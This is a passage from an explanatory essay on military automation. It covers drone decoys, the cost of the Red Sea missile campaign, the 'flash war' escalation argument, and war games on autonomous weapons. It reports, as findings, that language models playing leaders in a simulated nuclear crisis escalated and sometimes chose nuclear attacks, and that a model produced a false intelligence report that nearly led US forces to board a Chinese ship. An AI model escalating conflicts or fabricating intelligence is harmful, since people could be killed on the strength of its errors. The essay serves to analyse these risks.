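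Russia also uses decoys against air defence. The Associated Press reported in November 2024 that unarmed decoys made up more than half of the drones Russia was sending at Ukraine. Suppose that 60 drones approach a battery with 40 interceptors, half of the drones are decoys, and every interceptor hits. If the battery fires at each drone as it arrives, it will on average destroy 20 armed drones and 20 decoys before running out, and ten armed drones will get through however fast it fires. If its software recognises 70 per cent of the decoys but mistakes 10 per cent of the armed drones for decoys, the battery fires at the other 36 drones and only three armed drones get through.

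Defenders can also change the rule their systems follow. TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired* reports that the US Navy took about 40 days to analyse the data from an engagement early in the Red Sea campaign, and about 48 hours by January 2025. The Navy used the results to correct software and update training for ships heading to the region. An enemy who has spent a month learning how a ship responds may find that the ship now responds differently.

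### The cost of shooting down drones

In late 2023 the Houthis, who control much of Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea with missiles and cheap drones. In January 2025 Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who commanded the US Navy's surface forces, disclosed what its ships had fired in 15 months. The table combines that tally with the prices in Task & Purpose's *In 15 months, the Navy fired more air defense missiles*.

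| Ammunition | Number fired | Price of one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SM-2 missile | 120 | Up to $2.5 million | Up to $300 million |
| SM-6 missile | 80 | About $4.3 million | About $344 million |
| SM-3 and Evolved Sea Sparrow missiles | 20 together | $12.5–28.7 million for an SM-3 | Depends on how many were SM-3s |
| Five-inch shells | 160 | Far less than a missile | Small by comparison |

*Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* (Military.com, 2025) puts the cost of the missiles at well over $500 million. *Nearly $1B In Munitions Fired In Red Sea, Mediterranean* (Everstine) gives a higher figure from the Navy secretary, but it also covers other munitions and the defence of Israel. Military.com says the 220 missiles and 160 shells were fired in 380 separate engagements, but 380 is probably the number of rounds, since it is exactly the sum of the two. McLane said ships used about two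 rounds per incoming missile.

Gopalaswamy and Dant write that the interceptors cost a hundred times more than the drones, so the warships "lost the exchange while winning every engagement". At that ratio, a $2.5 million SM-2 interceptor would be used to destroy a $25,000 drone. A US official quoted in *Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* called this "just a terrible equation for us", but thought it was more realistic against the more advanced Houthi missiles.

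The comparison leaves out what the interceptor protects. If a drone has a 5 per cent chance of causing $100 million of damage, firing a $2.5 million missile at it prevents an expected loss of $5 million, not counting sailors' lives. McLane was therefore right that a captain under attack should not worry about the price. The price matters to the Navy over a long campaign, because the Navy has to replace the missiles and might need them for a war with China. A destroyer also has at most 96 launch cells and normally has to return to port to refill them.

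"Winning every engagement" also overstates the record. In December 2024, during a sustained Houthi attack, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18. The Navy's investigation, published a year later, faulted the captain's decision to fire as well as failures in training and identification equipment.

The Navy turned to cheaper defences, and by mid-2024 it was using Sidewinder and Hellfire missiles against drones. McLane also listed guns, jamming and aircraft among these defences. Fabey reports in *US Navy seeks to replenish, bolster surface forces* that the Navy is also developing lasers.

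Cheap defences tend to have a short range, which leaves less time to decide. A drone flying at 180 km/h needs about 80 seconds to cover the last 4 km to a ship. Gopalaswamy and Dant point out that a laser engages one target at a time and has to stay on it for several seconds. If it needs five seconds per drone, it can destroy 16 in those 80 seconds, but only eight if an operator spends another five seconds approving each target while the laser waits.

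This creates real pressure towards automatic fire, but the operator could approve each target while the laser is still burning the previous one, which would bring the number destroyed back to 16. Slow drones also give the crew minutes to approve a whole group before it comes within 4 km. The Red Sea figures are therefore a strong argument for cheaper weapons and for software that assigns them to targets, but a weaker one for removing approval, except when an attack is too large or sudden for anyone to review in advance.

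### How two automatic systems could start a war

Decoys and costs have visibly changed how forces fight. Escalation between automatic systems is still a prediction, with no publicly known case. The argument runs as follows:

1. Two forces operate close together in a crisis, and both have given their weapons advance permission to answer an attack.
2. One weapon fires because of a fault, a misidentified object or a decoy.
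3. The other side's sensors detect a real shot, and its weapons answer under their own rule.
4. The first side's sensors detect that answer as an attack, so its weapons fire again, and the exchange may spread to neighbouring units.
5. Leaders hear about it after people have died, when each side may sincerely believe that the other started it.

The usual comparison is with the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading programs reacted to one another. The Dow Jones index lost nearly 9 per cent within minutes and recovered in less than an hour (Keating 2026, *How AI could make wars go nuclear*). Scharre's *Army of None* uses the crash to explain the fear of a "flash war", which would be harder to reverse.

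The type of weapon matters most at the fourth step. A Phalanx that shoots down a missile gives the enemy's machines nothing to shoot back at. But if two automatic howitzers face each other across a border, every return shot gives the other side's radar a new detection. If each fired within ten seconds of detecting the other, they would fire 12 shots in the first two minutes, probably before a duty officer had reached a general by telephone. The flash-war argument is therefore much stronger for automatic counter-battery fire than for defences that only intercept. An interceptor can still start a crisis by destroying a crewed aircraft, but people would make the next decisions.

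### What the war games found

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND study by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, reports on a war game with AI and autonomous systems. The speed of these systems led to unintended escalation in the game. Players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. In a real crisis, the other side might not see such a signal, since a ship set to fire automatically looks the same as one whose crew approves each shot. Wong and colleagues call the study exploratory, and a single game cannot show how often such escalation would happen.

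*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger Stanford experiment that divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams advising an American president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. In the first round, each team set rules for a new AI weapon protecting an aircraft carrier group from swarms of small Chinese vessels. The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy and its crew's level of training. In the second round, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it had misfired and killed Chinese militia members. The teams then planned a response to a China that wanted either to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

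China's posture changed what the experts recommended, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no significant effect. Each of the four combinations of accuracy and training had only about 12 teams, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. It is still a little worrying that experts setting rules for a weapon did not respond clearly to how well it worked. The researchers scripted the misfire, so the game is evidence of how people react to an accident but not of how likely one is.

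In a later game, run by the Hoover Institution at Stanford in the autumn of 2025, Keating played an adviser to China's president. His team had an AI hub that could coordinate the defences of every ship in the area and had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests. The team required a person to give the final order before the hub fired. The hub still malfunctioned, killed Americans and brought the two countries close to war. Every group in the game kept the requirement for human approval, even as the crisis grew worse. That counts against the first step of the flash-war argument, although the players were not under real attack.

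*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a King's College London study, tested three language models as opposing leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. No model chose to withdraw or accommodate its opponent, though models sometimes reduced the violence. Large-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did happen.

These results have little bearing on automatic weapons, which follow rules and do not debate strategy. They matter more if commanders start asking such models for advice. Even then, small changes in the set-up can alter the outcome. Lamparth and colleagues ran their own game with three older OpenAI models and found that the models chose more aggressive actions when asked to write out the team's discussion first. Describing every player as a pacifist or as an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference. *Where Does AI Escalation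 Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which AI players represented two nuclear-armed states, and concludes that nobody yet knows why models escalate.

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after receiving an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. They came close to boarding the ship but did not, and no automatic weapons were involved. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed that the report was false. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model to produce it, according to Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*.

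Biddle's title overstates the case, since boarding one ship would not necessarily have started a war. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) also notes that the account rests on four anonymous sources. But the account shows that an ordinary human chain of command can carry a machine's mistake towards a confrontation. The time needed to intercept a ship also helped, because people could still call off the operation.

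### Buying time and setting limits

Defensive automation can also give leaders more time. If a ship's defences stop the first missiles, its government has no dead sailors to avenge and can wait for better information. In April 2024 Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel. Israel and its partners intercepted nearly all of them, and Israel answered five days later with a small strike. The interceptions probably made that restraint easier, though American pressure played a part. But a government that trusts its defences may take more risks, so over time defensive automation could make restraint less likely.

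Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) sets out both sides of the debate but finds too little evidence to settle it. Faster conventional war could make a nuclear state fear losing before its leaders can decide, and so lead it to delegate launch authority in advance. The opposing argument is that leaders dislike limiting their own options and armed forces want weapons that work. Horowitz expects states that are confident their nuclear forces would survive a first strike to take fewer risks with AI. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* agrees that no government is likely to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, but argues that machine speed can still make people more likely to start a nuclear war.

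Policymakers may find it easiest to restrain autonomous weapons in a slow crisis. Harvard's Belfer Center expects that they would limit these weapons during a Chinese blockade of Taiwan because of the risk of escalation. A blockade lasts for weeks, so they would have time to impose limits. An invasion would put much more pressure on them to remove those limits.

Engineers can build some limits into the weapons. An automatic howitzer could stop after two return shots until an officer allows more, which would break the loop at its fourth step. The flash crash gives some reason to think a pause would help, because prices in a key futures market began to recover after the exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. But the exchange could stop all its traders at once, and nobody can do that to two armies, so a side that limits its own howitzer has to accept that the enemy's may keep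 firing.

Rivals could therefore agree on limits before a crisis. Under Horowitz's proposed Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, states would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy. China might refuse, but Breaking Defense reports that experts in a game run by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Hoover Institution thought the United States should adopt safety rules for its uncrewed vehicles anyway. A drone that keeps its distance from Chinese ships is less likely to collide with one, whether or not Chinese drones do the same. CNAS (2024) suggests that like-minded states could also start without China and hope to influence others.
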